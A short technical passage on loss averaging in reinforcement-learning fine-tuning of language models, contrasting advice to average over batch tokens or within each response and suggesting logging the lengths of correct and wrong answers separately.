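Sources give conflicting advice on length. Verma objects to averaging over all tokens in the batch because it gives long correct answers more weight, and recommends averaging within each response first. Hugging Face advises against averaging within responses because it favours short correct answers and long wrong ones. Logging the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately shows which are getting longer.
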